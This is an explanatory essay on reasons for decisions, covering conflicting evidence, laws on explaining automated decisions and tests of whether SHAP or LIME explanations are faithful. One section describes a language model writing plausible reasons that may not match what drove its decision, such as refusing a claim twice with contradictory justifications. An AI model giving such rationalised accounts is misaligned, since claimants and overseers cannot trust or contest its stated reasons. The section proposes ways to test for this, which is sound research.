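"Resolve" is slightly misleading, because some conflicts have no discoverable answer. The decision-maker must explain how she dealt with the conflict, but she need not find who was right. For example, two competent experts may disagree about an old injury that nobody can now examine. The decision-maker can then write that she cannot tell who is right, and that the claim fails because the claimant had to prove it. The Canadian statute on veterans' pensions instead tells the panel to resolve any doubt in the applicant's favour. Either rule settles the claim without answering the medical question, and the losing side learns what was missing.

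### Which inconsistencies are major

These courts' decisions suggest a workable test, although none of them offers a formula. An inconsistency is major if a reasonable decision-maker could have accepted the rejected evidence and if accepting it, with every other finding unchanged, would have changed the outcome.

The refuse collector's case meets the test easily, since his claim would have failed if the two women were right. Dr Ali's case does too. The tribunal never chose between his account of a telephone call and the recruiter's, and if his was true, the finding of dishonesty was in serious doubt. The dispute between the council and the landowner who stopped keeping pigs fails the test, because the inspector would have refused permission even if the council's promise was genuine.

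Without the condition about what a reasonable decision-maker could accept, anyone could create a major inconsistency by adding a baseless letter to the file. Males LJ presumably had the same concern when he limited his fourth point to evidence that is apparently compelling. But the condition is easy to abuse, because an official who has ignored a report can claim afterwards that nobody would have believed it. The lower court more or less made that claim on the panel's behalf in Mr Dmitrienko's case.

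The test is hard to apply to people. Nobody can reconvene the panel, give it Dr Stuart's report and see whether it decides differently, so a reviewer has to judge from the papers whether the report could have changed the decision. A program is easier to test because an auditor can change one piece of evidence, leave the rest alone and run the program again.

### Two doctors and three letters

In an invented example, Daniel, a 54-year-old former warehouse worker, claims disability benefit. The doctor who has treated him for nine years thinks he can stand for two hours in a working day. A consultant who examined him once, for the benefits agency, thinks he can stand for six. Nothing else in the file is in dispute. If he can stand for six hours, he can do his old job and the agency will refuse the claim, but if he can manage only two, he qualifies. The conflict is therefore major if both opinions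 are credible.

The official could refuse the claim in a letter that ignores the conflict:

> The consultant examined you and found that you can stand for six hours a day. You can therefore return to your previous work.

Daniel learns what the official relied on, and the explanation may be entirely true. But he knows that his own doctor wrote to the agency, and he can't tell from the explanation whether anyone read her report. The Canadian panel made the same mistake.

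A second version asserts that the official struck a balance:

> I have carefully considered all the medical evidence, including your doctor's report. On balance, I find that you can stand for six hours a day.

This is a small improvement, because the official has at least recorded that the doctor's report was in the file, but it still gives Daniel nothing to answer. The official could use the same two sentences in any disputed claim, and could support the opposite decision by changing "six" to "two".

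The third version explains the preference:

> Your doctor says you can stand for two hours. She gives no test results, and her notes from March record normal strength in both legs. The consultant measured your strength and balance and watched you walk. His findings agree with her notes, so I prefer his opinion, although your doctor has known you for much longer.

Daniel now has something to dispute. He might reply that he saw his doctor in March about a chest infection and that she barely looked at his legs. He might also ask her to do the missing tests. The letter covers both factors the American regulation requires and acknowledges the best point against the decision. It does this in under 60 words, so the need for brevity doesn't excuse either of the other two letters.

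The third letter might still be wrong, or it might conceal the official's habit of siding with consultants. But the official has made specific claims about the file that anyone with the doctor's notes can check.

### Adding up the evidence

Now let a learned system decide Daniel's claim. A logistic model, one of the simplest kinds, adds up points for and against an outcome and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the consultant's opinion adds 1.8 points towards refusal, the doctor's opinion takes away 1.5, and everything else in the file cancels out. The total, s, is +0.3. The probability of refusal is

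p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57.

The agency refuses any claim with a probability above 0.5, so Daniel loses. If the doctor's opinion had subtracted 1.9 points, the total would have been −0.1 and the probability about 0.475, so he would have won.

The agency can read the points directly from a model this simple, whereas more complicated models need a separate attribution method to estimate them. It could therefore tell Daniel that the consultant's opinion counted 1.8 points against him and his doctor's counted 1.5 in his favour, a more exact statement than most officials could give. But if the agency lists only the factors that counted against him, the explanation will leave out his doctor's opinion, as the first letter did.

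Even the full list looks more like the second letter than the third. It shows Daniel how much the doctor's opinion counted, but not why it counted for less than the consultant's. The model also produced no finding about how long he can stand. The total of +0.3 means only that the refusal side came out slightly ahead when the agency added up the points, not that he can stand for six hours, two hours, or some time in between.

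Resolving an inconsistency matters when the same fact comes up more than once. Under the American rules, officials use the same assessment of a claimant's abilities to decide first whether he can return to his old job and then whether he could do other work. An official who accepts the consultant's six hours for the first question must also use it for the second. If the agency used a separate model for each question, one could give more points to the doctor and the other to the consultant, and neither calculation would reveal the contradiction.

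A defender of the model could reply that people do the same thing less openly, since a judge who talks about weighing evidence at some point simply finds one expert more convincing. That is partly true, but the judge in Flannery also had a preference, and the Court of Appeal wanted to know the reasons for it. The equivalent question for the model is why a consultant's opinion has a weight of 1.8 and a treating doctor's only 1.5.

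The answer depends on what data the programmers fitted the model to. If they used officials' past decisions, the points show roughly how those officials treated the two kinds of opinion. The officials may have had good reasons, or they may have trusted consultants because the agency was paying them, and the points would be the same either way. If the programmers instead used records of what claimants later proved able to do, the agency could say that consultants' estimates had been more accurate. That is a real reason to prefer the consultant, much like a judge's remark that one expert was better qualified. But it applies to consultants in general, and Daniel's doctor may be an exception.

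A model's score can reflect more of the particular case if the points for each report depend on the report's quality. Suppose a treating doctor's opinion takes away 1.9 points when it includes test results and 1.5 when it doesn't. The agency could then tell Daniel that his doctor's opinion counted for less because she reported no tests, and that he would have succeeded if she had included test results. This explanation is close to the one in the third letter, and it also shows him what to do next. The score still can't reflect an objection that nobody entered as an input, such as the chest infection in March.

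Small margins are less reliable than the probability alone suggests, because the points are estimated from a limited number of past cases. If each of the two figures has a standard error of 0.2 and the errors are independent, the difference of 0.3 between them has a standard error of about 0.28. The data would then barely support preferring the consultant. An honest agency would tell Daniel that the evidence was close to even and explain which rule it applies to such claims.

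The test of what is major also has a gap. Suppose Daniel's file contained two smaller disputes, one about how far he can walk and one about his sleep. Resolving either one the other way would lower the total by 0.2 points to +0.1, still a refusal, but resolving both the other way would lower it to −0.1, an award. Neither dispute is major by itself, but together they decide the claim, so a reviewer who tests conflicts only one at a time will miss them.

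### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can easily write a letter that looks like Daniel's third. It can quote both doctors, find the entry from March and state a preference for one of them. That removes the most obvious defect of a list of points, but a reader can't tell from the letter whether the stated preference affected the result.

Researchers could study this by giving a model many files like Daniel's, varied in a controlled way. The simplest measure is how often the reasons mention the rejected opinion. A stricter measure is how often they include a ground for rejecting it that a reader can find in the file, rather than a phrase like "on balance".

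Swapping the two opinions would be more revealing. The treating doctor would now say six hours and the consultant two, with the rest of the file unchanged. A model with a settled view of the evidence should still prefer the same doctor, so its decision should change. Suppose it instead refuses the claim both times, citing the consultant's objectivity in one letter and the treating doctor's long acquaintance with Daniel in the other. Each letter would look adequate alone, but together they would suggest that the refusal determined the model's choice of reasons.

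The researchers can also remove the ground the model cited. If it rejected the doctor's opinion because she had done no tests, they can add test results that support her and run the file again. If the model still refuses the claim, the missing tests may not have been decisive, although the consultant's evidence might have been strong enough to outweigh hers even with the tests. The researchers would need to look at the new reasons, and at many files, before concluding much.

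### Software that checks drafts for inconsistencies

The American disability agency already uses software to look for a different kind of inconsistency. Its Insight program flags possible errors in hearing decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program extracts the findings and reasoning from a decision's text, combines them with data the agency already holds about the claimant, and applies both hand-written and learned rules to look for roughly 30 kinds of problem. If a draft cites a regulation about older claimants, for example, Insight can check it against the claimant's date of birth. Insight doesn't suggest a remedy, and the interface reminds staff to treat each flag only as a starting point.

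Staff who review appeals have had the program since 2017, and those who draft hearing decisions got it nationwide in 2018. According to the Social Security Administration (2024), it alerts staff in real time so that they can fix problems before a decision reaches the claimant. That seems sensible, because staff in the appeals office had found that nearly all errors in decisions were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually worked.

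The evidence that Insight improves decisions is encouraging but limited. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases in the appeals office. Analysts who used the program recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. Supervisors sent back 12.6% of users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases. But use was voluntary, so more careful analysts may have been more likely to try the program. A second study of two of the flags found that more than 86% of them were correct.

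At the hearing offices, the auditors could not determine whether Insight had improved decisions or reduced the number that came back on appeal, because the agency had not collected the right data. Of the 274 users who answered their survey, 219 considered the flags accurate and 55 did not. One reported finding several legal errors in a decision that Insight had passed. Using Insight was then mandatory only for decisions that granted a claim in full, so a claimant like Daniel, whose claim had failed, had no guarantee that hearing staff would run it on his decision.

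The agency later developed some measures of its own. Social Security News (2020) quotes an official report that, by these measures, flags fell 31% for one group of decisions. Fewer flags may mean better reasoning, but a writer can also clear a flag by changing a few words.

Insight looks mainly for breaches of policy and for places where a decision contradicts itself. A decision would contradict itself if the official wrote on one page that Daniel could stand for six hours and on another that he could stand for two. The letter that ignores his doctor is consistent, because the official mentioned one opinion, followed it and left out everything that disagreed. A checker that is given only the draft and some basic facts about the claimant can't detect that the doctor's report exists. Glaze and colleagues write that tools like Insight will need the same information as human staff if they are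 to match them. A program that compared the draft with the whole medical file could have flagged that Dr Stuart's report was missing before Mr Dmitrienko had to.

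## What do laws on automated decisions require an explanation to say?

The duties to explain decisions that courts have developed for judges and officials mostly don't bind private firms such as banks or phone companies. Legislators have written separate rules for automated decisions, many of which do apply to private firms. These rules differ a good deal in what an explanation must contain.

The best-known requirements are in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts consequential decisions that a program makes on its own. A firm may use them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a statute authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people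 to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, which helps courts interpret the articles but is not itself binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded from this in 2017 that nobody had a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The EU's highest court took a different view in 2025, in a case about a phone contract.

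### The refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a customer identified only as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score.

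Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying that the company had already met its obligation. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the explanation didn't fit the decision. According to the information Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed, CK's credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment was that she couldn't pay ten euros a month.

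The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert listed the personal data used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said Dun & Bradstreet should also supply a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure.

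Dun & Bradstreet had only produced the score, and the operator had refused the customer. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had already held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score draws strongly on it.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism worked and the result. The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data the firm used. It must do so even when the calculation is complicated.

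The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, so a firm does not comply by sending a plausible account of some other calculation. If the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had produced the real assessment and why the result differed from the score it had given CK.

Sending the algorithm is not enough, because the judges said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible. This is a sensible objection to the expert's list, since CK could have received the formula and all her values without learning why she was refused. The judgment doesn't prohibit a firm from also sending the formula, which a customer who knows a statistician might want.

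The Court also suggested that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could accept a simpler explanation as sufficient, one that tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Dun & Bradstreet might tell CK, for instance, that she would have passed at a different address. The Court left the Vienna judges to decide whether such a counterfactual would be enough. A counterfactual would give CK something specific to object to, but it can be true and still leave out much of what affected the decision.

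The Vienna court's main concern was that customers be able to verify what a company tells them. Otherwise, it reasoned, any company could send them false information and the right would be worthless. The Court of Justice addressed this concern only partly. CK can use Article 15 to check that the data about her are correct and to see the credit profile. But the judges did not say that she must receive the comparison scores or any other means of testing whether the explanation matches the calculation.

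If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that Austria could not keep a law that normally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A firm can therefore no longer decide for itself what to withhold from the person as secret. An authority that receives the formula still needs someone who can understand it.

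An EU proposal to amend these safeguards was pending in May 2026. Experts consulted by the Staten-Generaal (2026), the Dutch parliament, objected that it went beyond the technical adjustments that such omnibus laws are meant for.

### Models too opaque to explain

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on how firms should apply the Court of Justice's judgment. Everyone should get a general explanation in advance, and a person who asks about their own case should get a specific one. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the specific explanation must include the personal data used as factors, how the data relate to the decision, and the essential elements of the algorithm. Those elements include any intermediate scores and the weight of each factor in that decision, although the Court had not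 expressly required weights.

Whether a firm can comply depends on its model. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes how the draft ranks models from insightful to opaque. A formula that prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre is insightful, because each extra square metre adds the same amount to the price of every house. Larger models may become partly transparent if the firm uses attribution tools such as SHAP or works out counterfactuals. An opaque model often has a great many inputs, and raising one can increase the result in one case and decrease it in another. The authority thinks no technique yet explains such models well enough for automated decisions. Before using one, a firm must therefore establish whether it will be able to explain the results.

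Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* gives large neural networks as an example of opaque models. Taken literally, the draft would bar a firm from using one to refuse loans without human involvement. The authority also has doubts about the middle group. It cites a study that found no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, so firms may have to add information to what their tools produce.

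The draft also rejects asking a language model to explain itself. A model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 can add that 3 times 3 is 9, which is an excellent reason to believe the answer but doesn't describe what happened inside the model.

A Finnish case in the draft shows why a list of factors may not be enough. A man asked why his loan application had been automatically rejected, and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. If a letter had listed "personal details" among the factors, it would have been accurate, but he would have learned almost nothing from it.

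The authority's advice on wording is less demanding than its list of contents. The authority advises firms to say plainly that they rejected the application and that the amount requested had the most impact, rather than "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1." The plain version is clearer, but it doesn't tell the applicant how much weight the amount carried or what else counted.

The draft also follows an Amsterdam court in telling firms to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly". This is reasonable for a letter that lists every factor a system might have used. But it could do harm when a firm reports the output of attribution tools, because the figures are estimates and the firm would have to sound more certain than it was.

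The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. In its notice for a CPDP workshop that month, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority promised final guidance later in the year.

### Has Article 86 started?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a machine's help. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one that screens job applicants, scores credit or assesses claims for public benefits. Someone who believes such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Prighter, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*).

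"Main elements" is vague. It presumably covers the main factors, since an explanation without them would hardly be meaningful, but Article 86 doesn't mention weights or counterfactuals. Article 86 could be more useful than the GDPR when, for example, a recruiter turns down an applicant whom the software scored at 7 out of 10, because the main elements of that decision might include the recruiter's own reasons as well as the factors behind the score.

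It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the original start date of 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending regulation came into force that postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, with those for the Annex III list moving to 2 December 2027. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and the postponement doesn't mention it, so read literally, the right has applied since August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also warns against assuming that every deadline has moved, though it doesn't discuss Article 86 in particular.

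A bank could still resist a request for an explanation by arguing that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027, because the EU postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. A court might accept that argument, but it isn't conclusive, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

The bank's better defence is a transitional rule, which the amending regulation also changed. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. If Ruth's bank is in the EU, installed its scoring model in 2025 and hasn't changed its design since, she might have no claim under Article 86 even in 2028. Those who supply or use systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

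### Principal reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. The rules come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), issued by the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), states that the reasons must be specific, indicate the "principal reason(s)", and accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

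An example from Regulation B, quoted in Venable (2023), shows how specific a reason has to be. A lender that looks only at references from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". According to the official commentary, quoted in the Federal Register (2024), a lender also doesn't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal by simply copying out the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score.

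These notices must therefore be sound, and complete as far as the principal reasons go, but they need not include weights or what would have changed the result. The commentary lets lenders choose how to pick the principal reasons from a score. For example, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants.

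The choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first. Suppose a lender refuses a woman who gets 10 points for time at her address and 20 for her payment record. People who barely passed average 30 and 32, so she falls 20 points short on address and 12 on payment record. All applicants average 35 and 50, which puts her 25 and 30 points short. Her address is the main reason by the first method and her payment record by the second. A notice usually has room for several reasons, so she would probably see both. But if the model used thirty factors, the two methods could produce different lists for the same refusal, and she wouldn't know which method the lender had used.

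The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Latest CFPB Circular Regarding Artificial Intelligence and Credit Decisions* (2023), the bureau's position in the 2022 circular was that a lender may not use a "black box" algorithm that prevents it from accurately identifying the reasons for its decisions. The 2023 circular added that lenders could not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample form if the reasons on it weren't the real ones. Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) objected that this conflicted with existing law and that the bureau had not consulted the public.

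The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal itself did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender must still give specific and accurate reasons. It did remove the regulator's explicit statement that a lender must not use a model if it can't extract such reasons from it. That conclusion is still hard to avoid, because a lender can't accurately describe factors it can't identify.

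### Colorado, California and Canada

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027 to organisations whose software materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education or essential public services. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the software played. It must also tell the person how to request more information, including the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.

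None of this necessarily tells the person why the decision went against them. For example, an employer could write that it rejected an application after a program ranked the candidates using their CVs and an online test. The 2024 Colorado law that this act replaces would have required the principal reasons for the decision. The new act leaves the details of the notice to rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, which could require more.

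The act is stricter about the information a human reviewer needs. A person who gets an adverse decision can ask for a review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, but the person who asks for the review may have to argue without knowing them.

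Colorado's act doesn't require firms to disclose trade secrets, but they must tell the person if they are withholding information. In the EU, the disputed information goes to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see, but Colorado's act has no such step. Lenders don't have to send a second notice if their federal one covers what Colorado requires.

California's privacy regulations apply to automated decisions from the same date, 1 January 2027. They are narrower than Colorado's law in one way, because they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. But they require a business to explain more to a person who asks. It has to say why it used the technology, what the outcome was, and how it used the program's output to reach that outcome. It also has to give enough information about the logic for the person to understand how the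 program turned their data into an output about them. That information may include the parameters that produced the output, so a business could give weights, but it doesn't have to. The regulations don't require a counterfactual either, and they also protect trade secrets.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not private firms. It sorts systems into four levels by likely impact. At the higher levels, a department that refuses someone a benefit or service must send an explanation with the decision. The explanation must cover the system's role, the data and their source, the criteria the system applied, and the output and how to interpret it. The department must also justify the decision, including the main factors that led to it. The directive is the only one of these rules that expressly requires reasons for the decision as well as an account of the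 machine's role.

### What the rules add and what they omit

| Rule | Factors used | Weights | Counterfactual | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Yes, the personal data used | Not expressly | One way to comply | No |
| Dutch draft | Yes | Yes | Suggested for complex models | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "Main elements" of the decision | No | No | No |
| US credit notices | Yes, the principal ones | No | No | No |
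| Colorado | Only types and sources of data, on request | No | No | Not in the notice |
| California | As far as needed to understand the logic | Optional | No | No |
| Canada's directive | Yes, the principal ones | No | No | Not expressly |

Laws on automated decisions add most to the ordinary duty to give reasons by extending it to companies. CK's phone operator was not a public authority, so without legislation it could have refused her and given no reason.

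Some of these rules also address causes more directly than courts do. Courts rarely ask whether an official's stated reasons were the real ones, but American lenders must describe the factors they actually scored, and European firms must describe the procedure they actually applied. The letter that blamed Ruth's debts would break the American rule even if her debts were a good reason for the decision. The Dutch draft goes further and allows a model to be used only if its decisions can be explained. Nobody can require an official to prove in advance that he will be able to explain his own thinking accurately.

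Under most of these laws, the reasons given don't have to be very good. A lender can comply by truthfully telling an applicant that the age of her car counted against her, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. A similar explanation from an English planning inspector would leave the central question unanswered.

The clearest omission is how the program handled conflicting evidence. Suppose a program refused Daniel's disability claim, and his doctor and the consultant had disagreed about how long he could stand. A list of principal factors might contain only the consultant's report. A list of the data used would include both reports, but not how the program handled the disagreement. A counterfactual might be that he would have qualified if the consultant had said three hours. Daniel could receive all three explanations and still not know why the program relied on the consultant's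 report over his doctor's.

A court might find the missing duty in the existing wording. If a program always gives a consultant's report more points than a treating doctor's, that rule is arguably one of the principles it actually applied, and a European firm would have to disclose it. In Canada, a department that follows the directive must also satisfy the courts, which expect officials to grapple with the key issues whether or not they used a computer. The act in Colorado does not impose a similar second duty on private insurers.

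One reason for the gap may be that these rules are written for a process in which nobody argues before the decision. CK had no hearing, so she had made no argument for the first explanation to answer. The GDPR lets her give her point of view to a human afterwards, and Colorado's reviewer must look at the primary evidence. Someone might first notice at this stage that two documents disagree. Yet Article 22 doesn't spell out what reasons the human must give for confirming the machine's decision, and Colorado's act doesn't require its reviewer to give any.

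## How can one test whether an explanation of a scoring model is faithful?

American and European rules both require a firm to give the real reasons for an automated decision. If the reasons come from an attribution tool such as LIME or SHAP, nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare them with. Researchers therefore change the application or the model and check whether the result fits the explanation.

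### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME reruns the scoring model on altered copies of one application and fits a simpler model to the scores. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that LIME gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, so that the simpler model approximates the scoring model for applications similar to the original. The simpler model is typically linear, and its coefficients are the explanation.

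SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are the facts in the application, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, such as the score of an average or approved applicant. The tool starts from the baseline and switches the facts to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the score. The change often depends on the order, so each fact gets its average over all possible orders:

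φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, and f(S) is the model's score when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The sum covers every set S that leaves out fact i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n facts in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

The values always add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. In a refused credit application from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), the average risk score was 0.3 and the applicant's was 0.68, so the contributions of all the facts summed to 0.38. With 20 facts there are over a million sets to score, so the software estimates the values from a sample.

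### Two facts and one refusal

Ruth's bank refused her because of her postcode and her recent move, and would have approved her if either had been different. Let the model's output be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and let the baseline be an applicant with neither fact. If the tool first changes the baseline postcode to Ruth's, the output stays at 0. Adding the move then raises it to 1, so the move gets all the credit for the refusal. In the other order, the postcode gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each fact gets 0.5.

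Suppose a second bank refuses anyone who has either the postcode or a recent move. Whichever fact comes first causes the refusal and the other adds nothing, so each fact again averages 0.5.

The two banks would give Ruth identical explanations, even though one change would secure approval at her own bank and she would need both at the second. If an auditor checked the second bank's explanation by removing one fact at a time, the model would refuse her every time, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that neither fact mattered.

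LIME can distinguish the two banks, though not very helpfully. Suppose it scores all four combinations of the two facts and halves the weight of a copy for each fact that differs from Ruth's. The best linear fit then gives each fact about 0.67 at her own bank and 0.33 at the second. If the user chooses equal weights instead, each fact gets 0.5 again at both banks. Even with the first weighting, Ruth could hardly guess from 0.33 that she must change both facts at the second bank.

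In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) found a similar problem with a proposal by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that American credit notices list the factors with the largest Shapley values. They imagine an applicant with a short credit history who also uses a high share of her credit limit. Together these add 4 points to her risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Her late payments add 3 points and her recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 points equally between her short history and her high credit use, so a notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either her credit history or her credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for her credit use,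 the notice would give her no reason to check it.

The baseline also matters, much as the comparison group does for an ordinary scorecard. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a very favourable baseline profile, at the 75th percentile on each factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a baseline near the approval threshold, because the applicant wants to know why she was refused, not why she scored below an excellent borrower. That seems right for a letter that explains a refusal.

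### Removing facts and rerunning the model

Deletion is the most direct test. The tester removes the facts that the explanation names and checks whether the model's score changes. If the explanation ranks the facts, the tester can remove the top fact, then the top two, and so on. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly.

Two common measures test the named facts as a set. Let s be the model's score in favour of the decision it made, x the full application, and R the set of facts the explanation names. As Shanklin and colleagues set them out, they are

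comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

A high comprehensiveness means that the decision depended on the named facts. Sufficiency measures how much of the score disappears when only the named facts remain, so, despite its name, a low value is better. Applied to the two banks, the measures give:

| Facts named in the letter | Measure | Refuses only if both facts hold | Refuses if either fact holds |
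|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 1 | 0 |
| Postcode | Sufficiency (low is good) | 1 | 0 |
| Postcode and recent move | Comprehensiveness | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode and recent move | Sufficiency | 0 | 0 |

At each bank, a letter that names only the postcode passes one test and fails the other. "We refused you because of your postcode" could mean that Ruth would have been approved with a different postcode, which is true at her own bank. It could also mean that her postcode alone was enough for a refusal, which is true at the second bank.

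Shanklin and colleagues think this ambiguity explains why tests of faithfulness so often disagree. Nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing exactly what it claims, and a list of factors leaves that unclear. They also prove that the disagreement can be complete, by constructing a model with four inputs and three rival explanations of the same output. Comprehensiveness favoured one explanation, sufficiency another, and a test of how well the explanation's numbers predicted the effect of changing each input favoured the third. A firm that calls its explanations "faithful" therefore tells a regulator very little unless it names the test.

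Neither measure detects irrelevant facts in an explanation. The letter citing "postcode and recent move" would still get perfect results if the bank added Ruth's debts, which had no effect on her score. So would a letter that listed everything in her file. To detect that the debts are irrelevant, a tester has to remove them both on their own and together with different combinations of the other facts, because a fact that makes no difference to the score when the rest of the file is present may matter once another fact is gone.

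### Applicants who could not exist

Most scoring models need a value for every input, so a tester can't delete an applicant's credit history without putting another value in its place, often the average. If the average applicant has 14 years of credit history and this one is 19 years old, the altered application describes someone who could not exist. The model wasn't fitted to such people, so its score for them may be close to meaningless. A large change in the score might then reflect the impossible combination of age and credit history more than the importance of credit history itself.

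LIME and SHAP also depend on altered applications, so the problem affects explanations as well as tests. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reduces the problem by replacing related facts together in blocks, which keeps a person's debts consistent with each other. But the method doesn't check whether the blocks are plausible in combination.

The results of a faithfulness test can be hard to interpret. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured the correlation between the size of each feature's attribution and the change in score when that feature was replaced with its average. For a neural network that detects intrusions, LIME's correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07 when the method was adapted to network protocols, while SHAP's stayed about the same, at 0.63 and 0.62. LIME's explanations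 may have become worse, but the correlation also depends on how features are replaced, so it is hard to identify the cause without a record of whether the replacements were valid.

The tester could refit the model without the features the explanation ranks highest and measure how much accuracy it loses. This avoids strange inputs, but it creates a different model. If the new model stays accurate without Ruth's postcode by using her broadband provider, the old one may still have relied on her postcode. An outside auditor usually can't refit a bank's model.

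Two studies from 2026 add reasons to be careful with good scores. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, an explainer that works by removing features often scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on a faithfulness test with similar logic, and the researchers suspected that the similarity had raised the score. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* reports a removal test on an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. The test gave about 0.62 for both SHAP and LIME, whether the researchers removed 3 features or 82, so it can't show which method ranks the features better.

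### Randomising the model

Another test changes the model instead of the application. The tester replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and runs the explanation tool again. The explanation should change a great deal, because the new model has learned nothing. If the tool still attributes the result to Ruth's debts, its explanation can't depend on what the original model had learned about debts.

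The tester can also shuffle the outcomes in the training data, so that the records no longer show who really repaid, and refit the model. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, recommend shuffling labels or features as a check on explanations from language models that score financial records. (In their experiments, four small models' own accounts of how each feature affected their scores matched SHAP for only 25% to 57% of features on average.)

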